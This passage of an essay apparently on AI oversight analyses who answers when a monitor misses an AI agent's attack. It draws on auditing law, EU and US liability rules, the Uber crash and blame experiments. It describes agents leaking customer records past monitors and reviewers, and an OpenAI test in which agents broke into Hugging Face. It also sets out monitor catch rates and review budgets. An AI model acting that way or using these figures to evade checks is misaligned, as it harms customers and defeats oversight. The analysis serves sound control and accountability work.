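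| Negligence | The former head of engineering | Possibly nobody | The reviewer or whoever set the quota, perhaps both |

The company should answer first in every case, because it is the party customers can find and it controls most of the records they need. The other positions help establish what its answer must cover and whether anyone should also be blamed.

### Several parties can each owe a full answer

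Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. A vendor's responsibility therefore doesn't reduce a manager's, though managers often talk as if responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided. In a standard example, two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death. Neither can use the other's shot as an excuse, because it doesn't change what they did.

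The example is harder if the victim would have survived a single bullet. Kiener thinks that each assassin still has to answer for the whole death, but whether each is more or less responsible than before depends on what causing something means. Each contributed less if it means transferring energy, because neither bullet was enough to kill, but more if it means making a difference, because the victim would have lived if either had held fire. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches the second view. The energy view is hard to apply to missed attacks, because a reviewer who overlooks an action transfers no energy to anything.

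Answerability avoids most of this dispute because Kiener treats it as all or nothing. Contributing more can strengthen someone's duty to answer and be a reason to question them first, but even a small contributor has the duty. The vendor whose monitor scored the action too low and the deployer that cut the budget may therefore each owe the customers a full explanation. But a reviewer who never received the action doesn't have to answer for this leak, even if they would have approved it, because Kiener doesn't count an unused backup as a cause.

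Dozens of people may qualify. Kiener argues that nobody can question them all, and that choosing only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether suitable people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility from nothing. Kiener now answers that it doesn't have to, because these people were already answerable, and the declaration gives others permission to question them first.

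A deployer could make such a declaration before the agent starts work by promising in its customer contracts to explain any harmful action the agent takes and naming the office that will do so. Customers would then know whom to ask, and the deployer could itself question its vendor and staff. The promise shouldn't protect the vendor or staff from investigation.

Two parties can each be fully answerable for a miss, and each owe a full explanation, but they should divide any compensation between them. If the leak costs customers €1 million, the customers should receive €1 million in total, not €1 million from the vendor and another €1 million from the deployer.

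### Two companies with the same weak arrangement

Suppose two companies halve their audit budgets against the advice of their red teams. One company's agent never attacks, while the other's leaks customer records. The managers made the same decision with the same information, but only those at the second company face angry customers. Philosophers call this moral luck, and it is a problem for any theory that assigns responsibility by outcome.

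The fair response is to blame both groups of managers equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does this because it depends on beliefs held before the decision, not on the outcome.

The difference is easier to defend for answerability, because only the second company has customers who were injured and can demand an explanation. Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts moral luck without removing it. It is partly luck whether a company has covered the cases that later matter. But the duty to answer doesn't depend on fault, so an unlucky company can answer fully without anyone concluding that it must have been careless.

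Who pays also depends on luck, but this may be less unfair than it looks. If every company pays for the harm its own agent does, a company with a weak arrangement faces the expected cost before it knows whether it will be lucky. The larger injustice is that a lucky company may never examine its decision. Its board could correct this by investigating near misses and reviewing every budget cut made against the red team's advice, whether or not an attack followed.

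### What auditors promise

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because they examine only part of a company's transactions and managers who commit fraud try to hide it from them. International auditing standards require auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. The standards state that a well-planned audit can miss a fraud, particularly one that involves forgery or collusion, and that the company's managers and board have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud.

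The public tends to expect more from auditors than they deliver, which accountants call the expectation gap. The accounting researcher Brenda Porter separated the gap into expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, duties that the standards should include but don't, and existing duties that auditors perform badly. The same distinctions apply to a missed attack. Customers may expect a monitor to catch everything, in which case they need a better explanation of what it can do. The company may also have set the audit budget too low, or a reviewer may have ignored the rules, and both of those problems call for a better arrangement.

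Outside auditors uncover few frauds. In a 2024 report on 1,921 known cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external audits first detected about 3% of them, while tips first detected 43%. The report omits frauds that nobody found, and other people may discover a fraud before the auditors arrive, so these figures don't measure how often auditors catch the frauds they could have caught. Even so, a company that relies on a monitor should make it easy for engineers and customers to report odd behaviour.

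Courts don't treat an undetected fraud as proof of a negligent audit. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a manager had overstated the company's inventory for years, and the auditors had relied on his certificates. The English Court of Appeal held that they were not liable because they had no reason for suspicion. One judge described an auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound. In the Thomas Gerrard case of 1967, the auditors noticed altered invoices and accepted the managing director's explanation. The High Court held them liable for failing to investigate.

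A miss resembles the first case if the attack got an ordinary-looking score, and the second if there was an alert that someone explained away. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert, which puts them closer to the Gerrard auditors, though they had a better innocent explanation for the alert.

Poor planning can also be negligent. In 2017, a US federal judge found that PwC had been negligent in auditing Colonial Bank, where employees had colluded with a mortgage company in a large fraud. PwC argued that the fraudsters had deceived it, but the judge found that it had not designed its audits to detect fraud. A deployer shouldn't excuse a miss just by showing that its agent was deceptive, because the arrangement exists to deal with deceptive agents.

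What counts as reasonable also changes. In the McKesson & Robbins scandal of 1938, much of the inventory an American company had reported turned out not to exist. The US accounting profession then began to require auditors to observe stock counts. The Kingston auditors' reliance on a manager's certificate would not meet modern standards. As monitors improve and become cheaper, using an audit budget or monitor that was reasonable in 2026 may become negligent within a few years.

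### Why a monitor is not an auditor

The first problem with comparing monitors to auditors is that a monitor doesn't control its own work. Auditors decide how much to test, and if the client prevents them from doing enough, they have to disclose this in their report or withdraw. The deployer sets a monitor's threshold and audit budget, and the monitor can't refuse to work if the threshold is too high or the budget is too small. This is like a company's managers deciding how many of its invoices the auditor can read. A deployer therefore has a weaker claim than an audited company to have relied on an independent check.

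Auditors can also ignore errors too small to affect a reader's decisions, under a principle called materiality, and they usually report months after the transactions. But a single small action by an AI agent can expose every customer's records in less than a minute, so a late or approximate check may not help much.

Auditors have detailed professional standards, licences and disciplinary bodies, so a court can compare an audit with what the standards required. AI monitoring has nothing comparable, which makes it much harder to say what catch rate a careful company would have achieved or how many human reviews it would have carried out. Until such standards exist, the company's own written rules and its red team's advice are likely to be the most useful evidence, although a careless company may have neither.

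Unlike an auditor, a monitor cannot testify, pay damages or lose a licence, so the supplier and the deployer have to answer for its errors.

### What the law requires in December 2026

An AI monitor cannot be a defendant, because it isn't a legal person and has no assets. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice to a passenger. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay. A court would probably also reject this argument from a deployer that blamed its monitor for a leak.

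Baum and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, while Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for staffing that oversight. Neither duty applies until December 2027 at the earliest, so a deployer can't yet be in breach. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't bind a company that only uses a model.

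A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether writing detailed rules for an agent counts as such a modification.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it explicitly includes software and AI systems. If several businesses are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the businesses can then divide the cost among themselves. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

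This would probably not help the customers in the running example. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. The customers would have a better claim if the agent had deleted their family photographs instead of leaking their records. The deployer could not use the directive to recover its own losses from the monitor's vendor either, because only individuals can claim. It would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

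For a leak, the more useful European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. People can claim compensation for damage from a breach of its rules, and a company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. This resembles the auditing cases, except that the burden of proof falls on the party with the records. In the running example, the red team's written warning would make that burden hard to meet.

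American law more often divides fault into percentages. Under Colorado's general rule, a defendant usually pays only its own percentage of the damages, so a victim may lose part of the compensation if one party at fault can't pay. Colorado's 2026 rule on dividing fault between developers and deployers is part of its law on automated decisions about people, in areas such as employment and lending. An agent that leaks a file isn't making that kind of decision, so the general rule would probably apply.

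In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's published accounts of the incident could help either side. Its admission that it should have responded earlier supports the claim that serious trouble was foreseeable. But OpenAI could argue that stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in. The state could reply that the company should have properly cut off the agents' internet access before the test began. The question would then be whether the design was negligent, as in the Colonial Bank case, as well as whether the on-call staff misjudged an alert.

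### Can a court divide fault between a deployer and a reviewer?

If the reviewer is an employee, a court will rarely need to decide whether the reviewer or the manager who set the quota was at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so customers can sue the company without proving which of them was at fault. This protects the customers, but a judgment against the company may not make clear whether the reviewer or the manager should change.

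For an outside reviewer, by contrast, auditing provides a precedent. In the 1980s, a foreign exchange trader at the Australian company AWA hid heavy losses. AWA's auditors saw that its controls over the trading were weak but didn't properly warn the board. In 1995, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held the auditors liable for negligence but reduced the damages because AWA's own management had also been negligent. If a deployer sued an outside firm that had reviewed its agent's actions, a court could similarly reduce the damages because the deployer had set too small a budget or ignored a warning.

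The nearest AI case is a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver was supposed to supervise the car, somewhat as a reviewer supervises an AI. But he was Tesla's customer, not its employee, and he had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The verdict is a poor guide to how a court would treat a reviewer who reads 100 actions a day and approves the wrong one.

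## Keep accountability from settling on the monitor by default

The logs seldom show who set the audit budget, so investigators who look no further than the logs will tend to blame the monitor or the reviewer for a miss.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming the nearest human operator protects the machine.

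One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water drained through a valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it, and other people had designed the control room that misled the operators.

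A reviewer can end up in the same position. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that a log may show a person approving 47 steps without showing where those steps lead. Suppose a reviewer approves a search for the customer file in the morning, a copy of it at noon and a transfer in the afternoon, each of which looks like ordinary work. The log then records the reviewer's approval of every step of the leak, but not who decided to show reviewers one action at a time.

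The monitor is even easier to blame, because a company can announce that its software failed without anyone losing a job. The announcement may be true, but it leaves out the people who chose and tested the monitor.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a property of a whole system and points out that accidents happen even when every component meets its specification. In the running example, about 92% of attacks will succeed even if the monitor scores actions as well as its tests predicted and the reviewers work through all 100 actions with normal care. An investigator who insists on naming a broken component will therefore blame one unfairly.

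### The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into both the driver and the company.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and that she was looking down for nearly a third of that time. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

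The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. Several of the company's choices have close equivalents in a monitoring arrangement.

| What Uber did | Why | Equivalent in the running example |
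|---|---|---|
| Made the car wait one second before any emergency braking | To avoid hard braking for false alarms | Raising the threshold and relying on the reviewers |
| Switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car | To avoid possible radar interference | Removing a second automatic check |
| Put one person in each car instead of two | To run more cars | Halving the audit budget |
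| Filmed its drivers but rarely watched the videos | It usually checked only after someone reported a problem | Never planting test cases |

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Its designers had also programmed it not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, leaving the driver to do that.

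The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched this driver's videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. The company knew that some drivers used their phones. Its occasional checks had caught 18 in less than a year, and it had retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers maintained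 that she had been looking at work messages while the show played on a different phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor told the judge that her one job had been to watch the road. The consequences for Uber outside the courts included withdrawing its self-driving cars from Arizona.

The case fits Elish's definition only in part. The driver broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death, so it was fair to blame her. It was less fair that she alone faced charges, because the company had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. A reviewer who approves each file after four seconds to watch television is in much the same position as the driver, but one who takes four seconds because the quota allows no more is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island.

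### Whom people blame when an AI is involved

Public opinion doesn't settle who is responsible, but jurors, managers and reviewers share it, and several experiments in 2026 measured it.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. In some versions both members were people, and in others one was an AI. The story did not indicate which member had caused the problem. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

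Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points, whether they imagined themselves in the job or judged somebody else. They also thought the human had more freedom to act than the AI. In the study that measured this perceived difference, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

Despite this effect, people still held the AI partly responsible. In the first study, participants with an AI partner took 48 points of responsibility themselves and left slightly more than half for the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the four studies (publish their plans in advance), though the results were all in the same direction.

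The finding matters most when the records of a missed attack are too poor to tell whether the monitor or the reviewer let it through. Observers may then lean towards blaming the reviewer because they assume a person could have acted differently. Good logs would remove much of this ambiguity and show how little freedom a reviewer with a tight quota had. The experiment can't show whether people would rather blame the deployer, because its scale included only the two team members.

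Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did include the deployer. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases in which a generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the cases involving a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data, the two that most resemble the running example.

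The jurors then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again. One juror had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, this juror lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. The deployer would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's share.

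How common this was depends on how much of the AI's share of the blame the deployer should have taken on. Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim. But that figure includes any juror who simply scaled up the other three shares to replace the AI's. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for such scaling, 27% of the judgments still shifted extra fault to the user or the victim. The 73% is the better figure for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for its staff.

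In the running example, the user is an engineer at the company that deployed the agent. If fault shifted from the agent to the engineer, the company would usually still pay the customers, but the engineer could lose their job. Shifting fault to the customers would be harder because they only handed over their records. The study is a limited guide to trials because the jurors answered an online survey and didn't deliberate together. The parties they could blame also didn't include a monitor or a reviewer.

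Human overseers also have views about their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten flights. Each flight ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some groups, an AI had greyed out the less safe actions, leaving four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about it.

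Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ from one another. All groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so participants with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer. Faas and colleagues didn't ask about the responsibility of the company that deployed the drone.

If reviewers respond in the same way, a company can simplify their screen without weakening their sense of responsibility, as long as the reviewers keep a real choice. An "approve" button and a comment box are not enough. But the volunteers in the experiment had nothing at stake, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. A reviewer given a second button that changes nothing might feel fully responsible for a miss they had no power to prevent, and so accept being used as a moral crumple zone.

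### When the monitor pays only for misses

Blame also affects how developers build and adjust monitors. A developer can train a monitor with penalties for errors, and a vendor whose contract penalises errors has reason to adjust its product.

If misses carry a penalty and false alarms carry none, the best policy is to flag everything. If both carry a penalty, the monitor does best to flag an action when

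odds that it is an attack > penalty for a false alarm / penalty for a miss

With a d′ of 2, an attack is e^(2t − 2) times as likely as a harmless action to score exactly t. The threshold for 100 reviews a day is t = 3.09, where that ratio is about 65. Harmless actions outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to 1, so the odds that an action at the threshold is an attack are 65 to 10,000, or about 1 to 150. A monitor choosing its own threshold would therefore flag 100 actions a day if it were penalized about 150 times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm.

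Suppose the company, angry about the leak, raises the ratio to 10,000. The best threshold falls to t = 1, and the monitor flags about 16,000 actions a day. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 160 people.

The company has one reviewer. If the monitor marks actions only as flagged or not flagged, that person has to pick 100 of them more or less at random.

| Actions flagged a day | Attacks the monitor flags | Attacks the reviewer reads |
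|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 0.8% |

As the monitor flags more, its own results improve, but the arrangement as a whole gets worse and blame shifts away from the monitor. After most misses, the vendor could truthfully say that its monitor had flagged the attack and that nobody read the flag. If the reviewer reads faster to keep up, the misses will instead be recorded as attacks that a person looked at and approved.

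There is still a good case for penalising misses. Misses harm customers, while false alarms mostly waste time, and a vendor that has to pay for misses has a reason to build a better monitor as well as to lower the threshold. Extra flags also do little damage if the company can check them easily, for example with a second model. If the company believes that a leak is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted review, then 100 reviews a day are far too few. Whoever owns the review budget has to raise it, because a harsher penalty on the monitor can't increase the number of reviews.

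To keep most of the benefit, the company should ask for ranked scores instead of simple flags, and credit the monitor with catching a test attack only if the attack ranks within the day's budget. Raising every score then gains the vendor nothing, because the order stays the same.

### When nobody holds the monitor to account

Uber's driver shows how a human overseer can stop paying attention when nobody checks on them. A monitor with fixed weights won't become less attentive through repetition, as a driver might by the 74th trip, but the people who maintain it can become careless. They may keep using it after the company upgrades the agent, without testing whether it can detect the new agent's attacks.

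A monitor that keeps learning from its reviewers can also get worse even if no one neglects it. On a normal day, reviewers judge 98 or 99 of the 100 actions they review to be harmless. A missed attack may stay hidden for months, so nearly all the feedback pushes the monitor towards lower scores unless the company adds planted attacks.

Organisations drift similarly. Kroll and colleagues describe how incentives move effort towards making a product work better and away from safety, which people tend to see as a source of cost and delay. An unaccountable monitor is easy to neglect because a month with no detected attacks looks the same whether there were none or the monitor missed them all.

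The argument for leniency is that people hide mistakes when they fear punishment. Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations and one another's, but its rules made phone use at the wheel a firing offence, and no colleague ever reported this driver. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so the people involved have less reason to stay silent.

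A company needs reviewers to be both candid and careful. It can encourage both by judging them on what they control, such as whether they open each file, how long they spend on it and how many planted attacks they recognise in a month. A reviewer who promptly reports an error should not be penalised for it. Uber made similar changes after the crash, when it put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove.

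### A record to write before deployment

Much of the unfairness after a miss comes from deciding only then what each party should have done. The deployer can prevent some of it by writing down, before the agent starts work, what it expects of the arrangement and what each party has agreed to. In the running example, with the original budget of 200 reviews a day, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Running example |
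|---|---|
| Expected catch rate at the chosen budget | The monitor flags about 19% of attacks, reviewers recognise 70% of those, and four in five of the ones they recognise are stopped in time. End to end, that is about 11%. |
| Basis for the estimate | A d′ of 2 for this agent and this monitor, a reviewer figure borrowed from radiology, and a guess about delays |
| Remaining risk, and who accepted it | If the agent tries to leak customer records, it will succeed about nine times in ten. The chief technology officer accepted this and has the power to raise the budget. |
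| Who can stop the agent | Any reviewer, at once and without permission. At night, the security engineer on duty. |
| The monitor's own breach | It leaves an action unscored, or it fails the monthly test and then a retest. One low score is not a breach. The vendor answers for breaches. |
| A reviewer's breach | Approving an action without opening it, or leaving the queue unread when there was time. One overlooked attack is not a breach. |
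| When the record lapses | At any change to the agent, the monitor, the threshold or the budget |

The monthly test could run 200 imitation attacks through the monitor without sending them to the reviewers. A monitor with a true catch rate of 19% should place about 38 of them within the budget. If the pass mark is 29, that monitor fails about 4% of the time, and one whose catch rate has dropped to 10% fails about 97% of the time. Over 12 months, a monitor that still catches 19% has a 39% chance of failing at least once, so the record requires a retest with new attacks before anyone calls a failure a breach.

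The record would have lapsed on the day the head of engineering cut the budget to 100 reviews. The chief technology officer would then have had to sign or refuse a new record that listed an end-to-end catch rate of about 8% and included the red team's warning. If the leak ranked 150th in the queue, investigators could see that the monitor's score was within specification, that the reviewers had read what they were supposed to read, and that they should examine the decision to cut the budget.

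The record might help even more before any attack. A manager who has to sign a statement that nine in ten attempted leaks would succeed will probably ask why a coding agent needs access to customer records.

The signed record could also become a moral crumple zone if a company gets a junior employee to accept a risk that only senior managers can reduce, so the person who signs must be able to change the budget or withdraw the agent. Staff may also fill in the form and forget it. Kroll and colleagues criticise safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk, and a record with invented numbers would be another such ritual. The company should compare the expected rates with the measured ones every month and correct its expectations. Its lawyers may object to putting an 11% catch rate on paper, where a court could later read it, but without such a record the company would struggle to show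 that it had considered the risk at all.

In July 2026, Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* made recommendations that overlap with this record. They wrote it for Data & Society, a research institute, and drew on fieldwork in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents. They warn that users of agents risk becoming moral crumple zones. They recommend that organisations deploying agents define in advance what counts as an incident and who can halt an agent, and that overseers have the time, training and authority to do the job. The record above covers only part of this, since it gives reviewers the authority to stop the agent but doesn't guarantee them enough time for each action.

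Passi and Singh argue that accountability has to start from failures that people can foresee, and that somebody must decide which errors are tolerable. They don't ask for an expected catch rate, or for the name of the person who accepted the attacks the monitor would miss. An expected catch rate makes the decision about tolerable errors easier to check. It may be harder to produce in the laboratory they studied, where an agent can reach a plausible result by a method no scientist would accept, and people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

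Their list is more complete on several points. They want the organisation to decide who can revoke an agent's passwords, make the agent repeat its work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. They also want incident reports to cover unauthorised use of tools as well as security breaches. They would adopt a system only with access to the vendor's logs, rules on how long the vendor keeps them, and the right to an independent assessment, so that investigators don't depend on the vendor's goodwill. The company in the running example should add these conditions first, because without the vendor's logs it may be unable to show whether a missed attack ever reached the monitor.
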